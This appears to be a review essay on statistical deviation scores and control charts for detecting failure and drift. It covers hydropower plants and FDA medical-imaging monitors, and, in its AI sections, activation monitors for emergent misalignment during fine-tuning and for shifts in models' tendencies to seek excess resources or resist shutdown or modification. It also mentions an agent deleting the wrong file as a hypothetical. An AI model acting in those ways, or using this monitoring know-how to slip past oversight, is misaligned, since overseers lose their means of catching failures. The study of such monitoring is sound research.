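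The probes' success gives some reason to hope that a distance score could also warn of loops. A linear probe can do so on Apertus and Llama, so the activations at that layer must change before a loop, or at least differ between responses that will loop and those that will not. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to healthy responses would rise if this difference were large compared with normal variation.

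The shift might well be too small for the distance to detect, because the distance covers all 4,096 activations while the probe measures only one direction. The control limit would also have to be very high, because a healthy response contains hundreds of tokens and any one of them can raise a false alarm. At the 5% setting, random alarms flag only about one token in 10,000. A limit that strict raises the shift needed in the earlier calculation for a layer of this size from nearly 15 standard deviations to about 19.

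A distance score could also give early alarms simply because a response is long. Few healthy responses run to 2,000 tokens, so the reference data would contain few activations from that late in a response. Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each range of token positions, as Seligmann and colleagues do for positions in a plan, might reduce this problem.

The test would not be difficult to run, because PREWARN requires only a score for each token. A researcher could fit the distance score on the healthy training responses, set the alarm limit on the validation responses, and compare the first alarms with those from the probe and from random alarms.

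Language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools, pose much the same difficulty as robots. De Negri and colleagues note that *PrefixGuard*, a monitor for such agents, fixes its false alarm rate in advance but has labels only for whether a run failed, not when. It therefore measures how early an alarm is from the end of the run, as VLA-FAIL does. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 10 and carries on until step 50, an alarm at step 30 counts as early even though it comes too late to prevent the deletion.

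### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

The last study follows a model through training rather than through a single response. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this change from the model's activations, without generating and grading answers at every stage.

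The researchers first found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they gave the original model system prompts that either expressed or contradicted the trait, and took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction since the start of fine-tuning.

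A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%. The researchers trained one forest per model on fine-tuning runs with four datasets, for which they had graded the model's answers at each checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Because the monitor must learn from examples of misalignment, it is a trained detector rather than a deviation score.

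On three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 251. In 24 runs, the share of misaligned answers rose above 6% during training. The first alarm came before this happened in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero.

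The five alarms counted as false all occurred in runs that later crossed the line, so they were early warnings. They would also explain the average lead. If five checkpoints were early and four were late, by ten steps each, the net lead is 10 steps over 24 runs, or about 0.4 steps per run.

The lack of lead time is unsurprising because the forest learned to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. If it did this perfectly, its alarm would always coincide with the crossing. De Negri and colleagues instead trained their probes to fire 256 tokens ahead, and the probes mostly fired early on two of three models. Nghiem and colleagues could similarly train a forest to predict the rate several checkpoints later. A deviation score has no training target to shift to a later time, so it can give early warning only if the system becomes unusual before it fails.

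An alarm at the crossing is still useful here because developers don't normally release a model halfway through fine-tuning. They have time to stop the run or grade the model's answers before anybody relies on them. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when such an evaluation is worth running.

The comparison method closest to a deviation score used the straight-line distance, not the Mahalanobis distance, between the current average activations and those at the start. A random forest trained on graded checkpoints then estimated misalignment from that distance. This method had the same 2.0% false positive rate as the seven-trait monitor, but it missed 24% of the misaligned checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the seven-trait monitor. The timing figures above are for the seven-trait monitor, so they do not show when an alarm based on distance would have come.

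Another experiment suggests why distance does worse. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. Models trained on the dangerous advice gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, while those trained on the harmless answers gave almost none. Yet harmless fine-tuning moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as dangerous fine-tuning did on Llama, and 65% as far on Qwen. A distance limit low enough to catch the dangerous runs early would probably also stop many harmless ones. The seven-trait monitor could use the direction of the movement as well as its size, and at the 6% limit it raised false alarms on only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

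## Records from industrial plants and deployed medical AI

Industry has the longest record of using deviation scores outside the laboratory, because engineers were charting T-squared on running machinery long before anyone applied such scores to neural networks. Early alarms have helped operators avoid costly shutdowns, but many alarms have had harmless causes. Medical AI has a much shorter record. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that control charts can detect a simulated influx of unusual scans within days, but they did not measure whether a diagnostic model's accuracy fell at the same time.

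### T-squared on plant sensors

T-squared suits industrial plants because physical laws relate their measurements to one another. The flows and temperatures in a heat exchanger, for example, have to satisfy an energy balance, so readings that break their usual relation suggest a leak, a blockage or a faulty sensor. Many plants also have several sensors that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the difference between two thermometers on the same bearing normally has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. If one of them reads 2°C too high, the difference is ten standard deviations from normal, and T-squared is at least 100 whatever the other sensors show.

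Overlapping sensors also create directions with almost no variance, where the covariance estimate is least reliable. Engineers therefore often compress the readings first with principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated combinations of the variables and ranks them by variance. They keep the first k combinations and compute T-squared on those alone:

T² = t₁²/v₁ + … + t_k²/v_k,

where tᵢ is the new reading's value on the i-th combination, measured from the reference mean, and vᵢ is the variance of that combination in the reference data. The squared prediction error, which Yu and Sun use for the remaining directions, is the squared distance between the actual reading and the closest reading that the retained combinations can reproduce.

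In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.9, the first combination is the direction in which they agree, with a variance of 1.9. If engineers keep only that combination, the point (3, 3) has a T-squared of 18/1.9, or 9.5, and a squared prediction error of 0. The point (1.5, −1.5) has a T-squared of 0 and an error of 4.5, compared with an average error of 0.1 for normal cases. Engineers would therefore need both statistics to detect both points.

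A high T-squared and a large error also tend to have different causes. A high T-squared with a small error means that the plant is at an extreme setting, such as an unusually heavy load, but the usual relations between its measurements still hold. A large error means that those relations no longer hold, which is more likely to indicate a fault.

T-squared computed on the retained combinations can respond late to a change. *PERCEPT* (Zheng, Mak and colleagues, 2022) used images of the sun in which a flare becomes brighter and more pronounced from the 49th image onwards. Each image was reduced from 67,744 pixels to its first 15 principal components. T-squared rose only slowly after the change, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that it had not captured the features that changed. This is probably because the leading components describe how the images usually vary, and a flare may not appear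 in those directions. The squared prediction error might have responded sooner. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, but the weakness follows from the formula for T-squared.

### Sixteen months at two hydropower plants

Betti, Crisostomi and colleagues (2019), in *Condition monitoring and early diagnostics methodologies for hydropower plants*, compared T-squared with their own deviation score at two plants in Italy. One plant supplied 630 sensor signals and the other 60, with a reading every minute. The reference data ran from May 2017 to March 2018. The researchers then monitored both plants from April 2018 to July 2019, retraining their model every two months.

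The score depends on how far a new reading lies from the closest states in a self-organising map, a grid of typical operating states learned from the reference data. A plant may have several normal modes, such as generating power and pumping water back uphill. T-squared measures distance from a single mean, which may lie between those modes. A single overall mean similarly failed to describe an image classifier with separate classes.

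The paper lists 22 warnings from the map-based score, with the operators' explanation of each:

| Explanation | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Effects of unusual weather | 5 |
| Maintenance work under way | 2 |
| Anomaly that operators considered irrelevant | 3 |
| Problem with a sensor, monitoring equipment or data | 5 |
| Still under investigation | 7 |

Ten of the 22 warnings came from weather, maintenance or anomalies that did not matter. The plants' existing monitoring systems had reported none of the 22 events, so the score added information, but much of it concerned conditions that were merely unusual.

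The most valuable warning came in October 2018, when a temperature sensor in a generator began to read too high, though still below the plant's own alarm threshold. The map-based score crossed its limit on the day the anomaly began. Operators confirmed the problem and restored the sensor from 12 October. Had the readings kept worsening, the generating unit could have stopped, and the researchers estimate that preventing this saved between €25,000 and €100,000. T-squared rose at about the same time but would have raised several false alarms earlier.

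In the second case, faults in the reference data delayed the warning by about a month. The map-based score flagged the gases in a transformer at the beginning of June 2018. Operators then recalled similar episodes from the reference period, which nobody had recorded as faults. When the researchers removed those episodes and recomputed the score, the anomaly appeared to have begun a month earlier. A separate gas monitor had been recording rising values since 22 April without raising an alarm. T-squared reacted 20 days after the map-based score.

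These comparisons probably make T-squared look somewhat worse than it is. Betti and colleagues describe only two cases in detail, and they smoothed their own score over 12 hours but don't mention smoothing T-squared. They also set the T-squared limit at the mean of the historical scores plus three standard deviations. With 60 jointly normal signals, about 0.4% of readings from normal operation would exceed that limit, or about six a day. They require T-squared to stay above the limit before they call the process out of control, but smoothing would have been a fairer way to suppress brief peaks.

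### Charts that accumulate evidence

Each point on a plain T-squared chart depends only on the current reading or batch. Allévius and Höhle (2018) explain in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, a handbook chapter on disease surveillance, that T-squared therefore does not accumulate evidence over time and is ineffective at detecting small and moderate changes. Ten slightly high readings in a row may be strong evidence of a shift, even though none is remarkable by itself.

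A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations. For a measurement x with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum for upward shifts is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the sum drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. An exponentially weighted chart instead plots a running average,

zₜ = w xₜ + (1 − w) zₜ₋₁,

in which older readings gradually lose influence. Seligmann and colleagues used the same kind of smoothing to measure how much a robot's successive plans disagreed.

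Suppose the daily average of a measurement has shifted up by about one standard deviation. The table covers the ten days after the shift, with k = 0.5 and w = 0.2. The alarm limits are 3 for the reading itself, 5 for the cumulative sum and 1 for the weighted average.

| Day | Reading | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
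| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.99 |

The weighted average crosses its limit on day 8 and the cumulative sum on day 10, while no single reading comes near 3. For normally distributed readings, the plain chart takes 44 days on average to detect a shift of this size and raises a false alarm about every 370 days. A pair of cumulative sums, one for each direction, takes about 10 days and raises fewer false alarms, about one every 465 days.

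The plain chart is better at catching isolated extreme readings. A single reading of 4 would cross its limit immediately, but add only 3.5 to the cumulative sum and 0.8 to the weighted average.

With many variables, averaging the readings before computing T-squared can reveal a small lasting shift much sooner than adding up T-squared values. Allévius and Höhle describe a remedy that takes the square root of T-squared at each time point and feeds it into a cumulative sum. Zheng and colleagues describe another that averages the readings over a recent window before computing the distance. If 100 variables undergo a lasting shift of one standard deviation in one direction, each T-squared value rises by only 1 on average, from 100 to 101, while normal values have a standard deviation of about 14. If the operator adds up the T-squared values, the average total takes roughly 1,100 readings to reach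 a 99% limit. If the operator averages the readings first and computes T-squared for that average, 36 readings are enough. Averaging first lets the random parts of the readings largely cancel, which they can't do once squaring has made them all positive.

T-squared also does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. Allévius and Höhle point out that an outbreak can only raise the number of cases, yet T-squared increases even when the number falls. Similarly, a sudden drop in complaints about an AI service could raise the same alarm as a sudden increase.

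### What carries over to software

A cumulative chart works well for wear because every later reading adds evidence of the same fault. One harmful answer from a language model usually doesn't affect the next user's conversation, so later readings add no evidence of that failure.

Other software failures persist. A hospital may replace a scanner, a provider may update a model, or an error in a data pipeline may swap two columns. These changes affect every case until somebody corrects them, and the methods used in plants suit them quite well. Operators can also investigate each alarm and remove confirmed faults from the reference data, as Betti and colleagues did.

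Software that never changes can still become wrong as the physical system it models wears. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) study models that predict how a physical system will behave, and they name wear, ageing and faults as causes of drift. Such a model may receive ordinary inputs and make its usual predictions even though the machine now responds differently. As with the bank's new card fee, a Mahalanobis distance computed from inputs or activations could not detect this change, because the inputs and activations would still look normal.

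Chen and colleagues therefore compute the distance from loss gradients, which show how each of the model's parameters would need to change to fit the latest outcome better. Suppose a model predicts that an outcome equals 2x. For x = 1, outcomes of 2.1 and 1.9 produce gradients with opposite signs, so the gradients average out under normal conditions. If wear changes the true relation to 2.5x, nearly all the gradients for positive x have the same sign, and their average moves away from the reference mean. This score responds to errors rather than just unusual inputs, but it requires the actual outcome for each prediction. A machine's sensors supply that outcome within moments, whereas a bank or hospital might wait months for it.

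New AI services also tend to have a short history, and short baselines cause false alarms. Allévius and Höhle analyse a surveillance rule that raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, normally distributed counts would trigger it 0.13% of the time, or about once every two years. Because the rule estimates both from seven days, the rate is about 1.5%, or one false alarm every two months. The rate can be even higher for small counts, and is almost 10% in one example with an average below 2. Counts of rare incidents, such as serious complaints about an AI assistant, would have the same problem.

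### Control charts on medical images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, applied these charts to images that a medical AI system might receive by mistake. They wanted to detect both single unusual images and a gradual rise in their number.

The researchers set two tasks: separating CT slices that cut horizontally across the body from slices in other directions, and separating chest X-rays from other medical images, such as ultrasound and X-rays of bones. Simple image statistics, such as average brightness, did not work for the second task, so they trained neural networks and used the networks' activations instead. They measured each image's distance from the mean of the familiar training images, using either the Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity (the cosine of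 the angle between two vectors). They flagged an image if its score was more than three standard deviations from the average training score.

The table gives the share of unusual images caught and the share of familiar images that raised a false alarm. The autoencoder learned only to compress and rebuild images, while the classifiers learned from labeled images.

| Network and score | CT: caught | CT: false alarms | X-ray: caught | X-ray: false alarms |
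|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Mahalanobis | 0.3% | 0.1% | 90.5% | 4.9% |
| Classifier, Mahalanobis | 97.7% | 15.1% | 97.1% | 1.5% |
| Classifier, cosine | 98.5% | 17.0% | 98.0% | 0.9% |

The CT classifier was trained on slices labeled as familiar or unusual, so its good result does not show that a deviation score can work without examples of what it should catch. The autoencoder had no such examples and missed nearly every unusual slice. The X-ray experiment is a fairer test because its classifier learned only to separate healthy chests from abnormal ones. Its activations also separated chest X-rays from other images, but this task was relatively easy because the other images look very different.

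The false alarm rates are much higher than expected from the limits. For normally distributed scores, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm rate of 0.27%, but the CT classifier raised alarms on 15% of familiar slices. This may be because Zamzmi and colleagues set the limits from the network's own training images, whose activations often cluster more tightly than those of new images.

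Images closer to the training data were harder to detect. When the researchers treated X-rays of children as unusual, the method caught 89% of them and raised a false alarm on 11% of the adult X-rays. Some patients in the children's collection were nearly adults, so their images looked much like the reference data.

### Detecting a rise in unusual images

Zamzmi and colleagues tested drift detection by simulating 60 days with 100 images a day. At most 1% of the images were unusual in the first month. In the second month, the share rose to 3–5% in the CT simulation. For X-rays, the paper reports 2–4% in one place and 3–5% in another. The charts tracked each day's average cosine similarity, not the Mahalanobis distance.

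The plain chart raised one alarm in the CT simulation, on day 37, and then returned to normal. It raised none in the X-ray simulation. The cumulative sum detected the change in CT slices after two to four days, depending on the allowance k, and the change in X-rays after one or two days.

Zamzmi and colleagues conclude that cumulative sums are better suited to drift, which agrees with the theory. But the plain chart may have done worse than necessary because its limits were too wide. According to the description of the method, the limits for daily averages came from the standard deviation of single images. An average of 100 images varies only a tenth as much, so those limits would be ten times too wide. If an unusual image typically scores 20 standard deviations from the mean, four such images in a batch of 100 move the average by 0.8 standard deviations, which is within a limit of 3 but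 exceeds the correct limit of 0.3.

The published table lists no false alarms from the cumulative sum during the first month, but 30 days is too short to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A chart that raised a false alarm every 30 days on average would have a 36% chance of raising none in that month. In a further simulation with children's X-rays, the cumulative sum raised several false alarms before the change. The researchers attribute these to the wide range of ages among the children, but few or none of the children's images should have been in the stream before the change.

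In the study, "accuracy" means how well the method separates familiar from unusual images. Zamzmi and colleagues did not run a diagnostic model on the stream, so the results cannot show whether an alarm would have come before a rise in wrong diagnoses. A chart that detects misdirected CT slices is still useful, because a hospital can stop them before any model processes them.

### When drift matters

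Zamzmi and colleagues cite one study in which a model's performance fell on images from a different type of eye scanner, and another in which models for brain scans did much worse on clinical patients whose scans had different tissue contrast. These examples show that drift from changed equipment or patients can cause failures, but they don't show how often a drift alarm would coincide with one.

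Operators often use drift as a substitute for performance because they lack correct labels while the model is running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and industry publications, describes this as a common reason for monitoring data drift. This is a reasonable starting point, but an alarm on harmless drift can lead an operator to retrain a model that works well.

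Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for changes in the data separately from falls in performance. Hospitals would first test whether the data have changed. If they have, hospitals would then test whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount and try to identify the patients affected. The paper cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

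This sequence uses a deviation score sensibly: the score runs continuously without labels, and when it raises an alarm, the hospital pays doctors to label some recent cases. This approach cannot catch failures that leave the inputs unchanged, as when a new medical guideline makes the model's old advice wrong. Dolin and colleagues include a test for this kind of change, but it also needs labels, so a hospital would have to label some cases regularly, even without an alarm.

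A test aimed only at harmful shifts has to define how much loss is acceptable. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data, an ordinary test will detect any change, however small. With about 190,000 labelled cases, for instance, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 94.9% is twice the standard error, but few operators would want to replace a model because of it.

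Heinrichs therefore proposes an alarm only when the measured quality differs from a target by more than a tolerance Δ plus a margin for random error:

|estimated quality − target| > Δ + margin.

The method estimates current quality by fitting a line to recent measurements, giving less weight to older ones. The margin grows with the noise in the measurements and shrinks as their number increases. It also accounts for similarity between measurements taken close together and for the higher chance of a false alarm when tests are repeated.

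Suppose the target accuracy is 95% and the tolerance is one percentage point. For simplicity, the margin here is two standard errors, with no allowance for repeated tests. With 1,000 recent labelled cases, the margin is 1.5 points, so the alarm goes off below 92.5%, compared with about 93.2% for 4,000 cases. If true accuracy has fallen to 93%, the smaller sample will usually miss the drop, while the larger one will detect it more often than not. Detecting harm reliably can therefore take thousands of labelled cases.

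The mathematical guarantee assumes that quality changes smoothly and that measurements far apart in time are almost unrelated. A new scanner could violate the first assumption by changing quality abruptly, although Heinrichs reports that the method still worked in experiments with abrupt changes. The test also raises an alarm when a model improves, which Heinrichs defends by arguing that an unexplained improvement should be investigated. The second test of Dolin and colleagues responds only to a decline.

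If labels are unavailable, Heinrichs suggests monitoring the model's confidence instead. But confidence can also be an unreliable guide to accuracy, since a ruler in a skin photograph could make a classifier more confident without making it more accurate.

### Learning the direction of the shift

A narrow measure of drift detects the expected change quickly but may miss any other. A broad measure covers many changes but is less sensitive, as is a deviation score spread over hundreds of variables. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, try to make drift detection more sensitive without deciding in advance what to look for. One of their datasets comes from a hospital's AI scribe, a system that writes up medical consultations.

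Their monitor learns a direction from the stream itself. At each step it uses only past data to choose a function that should have higher values after a shift. It then compares the function's value for the new case with its average over a set of normal cases. If r is the difference and b is the size of the bet, the running total becomes

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + b r).

An alarm goes off when M reaches a limit such as 1,000. If b × r is always zero, M grows by 1 at each step and reaches 1,000 in 1,000 steps. If the function detects a real shift and b × r is 0.05 each time, M takes 80 steps. When nothing has changed, no choice of function can make r positive on average, so the monitor can keep changing the function and still limit false alarms. With a large enough set of normal cases, a limit of 1,000 approximately ensures an average of at least 1,000 cases before a false alarm.

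Zhou and colleagues report adequate control of false alarms with as few as 30 normal cases. On three real datasets, their adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors at the same false alarm level. The method detects change rather than harm, and the theory assumes that successive cases are independent, so a weekly cycle in the kinds of patients seen could look like a real shift.

### Language models in service

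*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes similar monitoring for language models after release. An operator would score each interaction, for example by whether the model refused or whether a user corrected it, and apply a chart that detects lasting changes in the scores. Xie favours scores based on the visible record of prompts, answers and feedback, because outside analysts often cannot obtain a model's activations. Such scores measure failure more directly than a distance in activation space, but someone has to choose them in advance. The article does not report results from a live service.

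Fixed reference data may also be unsuitable for systems that keep changing. Xie cites *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) in connection with AI agents that learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. Updating the reference data keeps it current but can hide a slow decline. Suppose a measurement drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a week. After 30 weeks, it is three standard deviations from a fixed reference. If the operator replaces the reference every eight weeks with the previous eight weeks of data, the gap never exceeds about 1.2. Keeping the original reference alongside the updated one would show both sudden and slow changes.

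Providers change models in ways that users may not notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan wants to measure such changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction.

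With Kaplan's instrument, a model answers the same questions before and after a change, and another AI model classifies the answers. Thirty questions test whether the model seeks more resources or access than a task requires, and another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Answers to the different wordings tend to agree, so the statistical analysis treats each question, not each wording, as an independent observation. A third set contains 35 harmful requests.

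To calibrate the instrument, Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from one unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. He then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The instrument reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, and harmful advice caused much larger shifts than correct advice.

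The change was concentrated in particular dispositions, and Kaplan reports that a single overall score would not have shown it. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, two had shifted clearly while the overall score did not change. To avoid relying on a chance result, he wrote new questions for those two before running the main experiments.

A multivariate deviation score can avoid this loss. Suppose each of seven measurements has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them shifts by 4. The average of the seven moves by only 0.57, or 1.5 times its own standard deviation, which would not normally raise an alarm. T-squared on the seven measurements would average 23, above its 99% limit of 18.5. Dilution makes the score weak on thousands of activations, but its effect is modest with so few variables. The operator would still have to look at the individual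 measurements to see whether the change was harmful.

Kaplan also found that a model's activations can change while its answers barely do. He used the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues to read the activations of both fine-tuned models. In Llama, the readings and the answers shifted together as the share of harmful advice in the training data grew. In Qwen, which reasons step by step before it answers, the readings also shifted steadily, but the answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

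An alarm based on the activations could therefore have warned of bad answers that would appear only if an operator later disabled reasoning to save money. If the operator never did so, most of those alarms would not be followed by a visible failure. The trait monitor depends on directions found from labelled prompts, so the result does not show that a Mahalanobis distance would have given the same warning.
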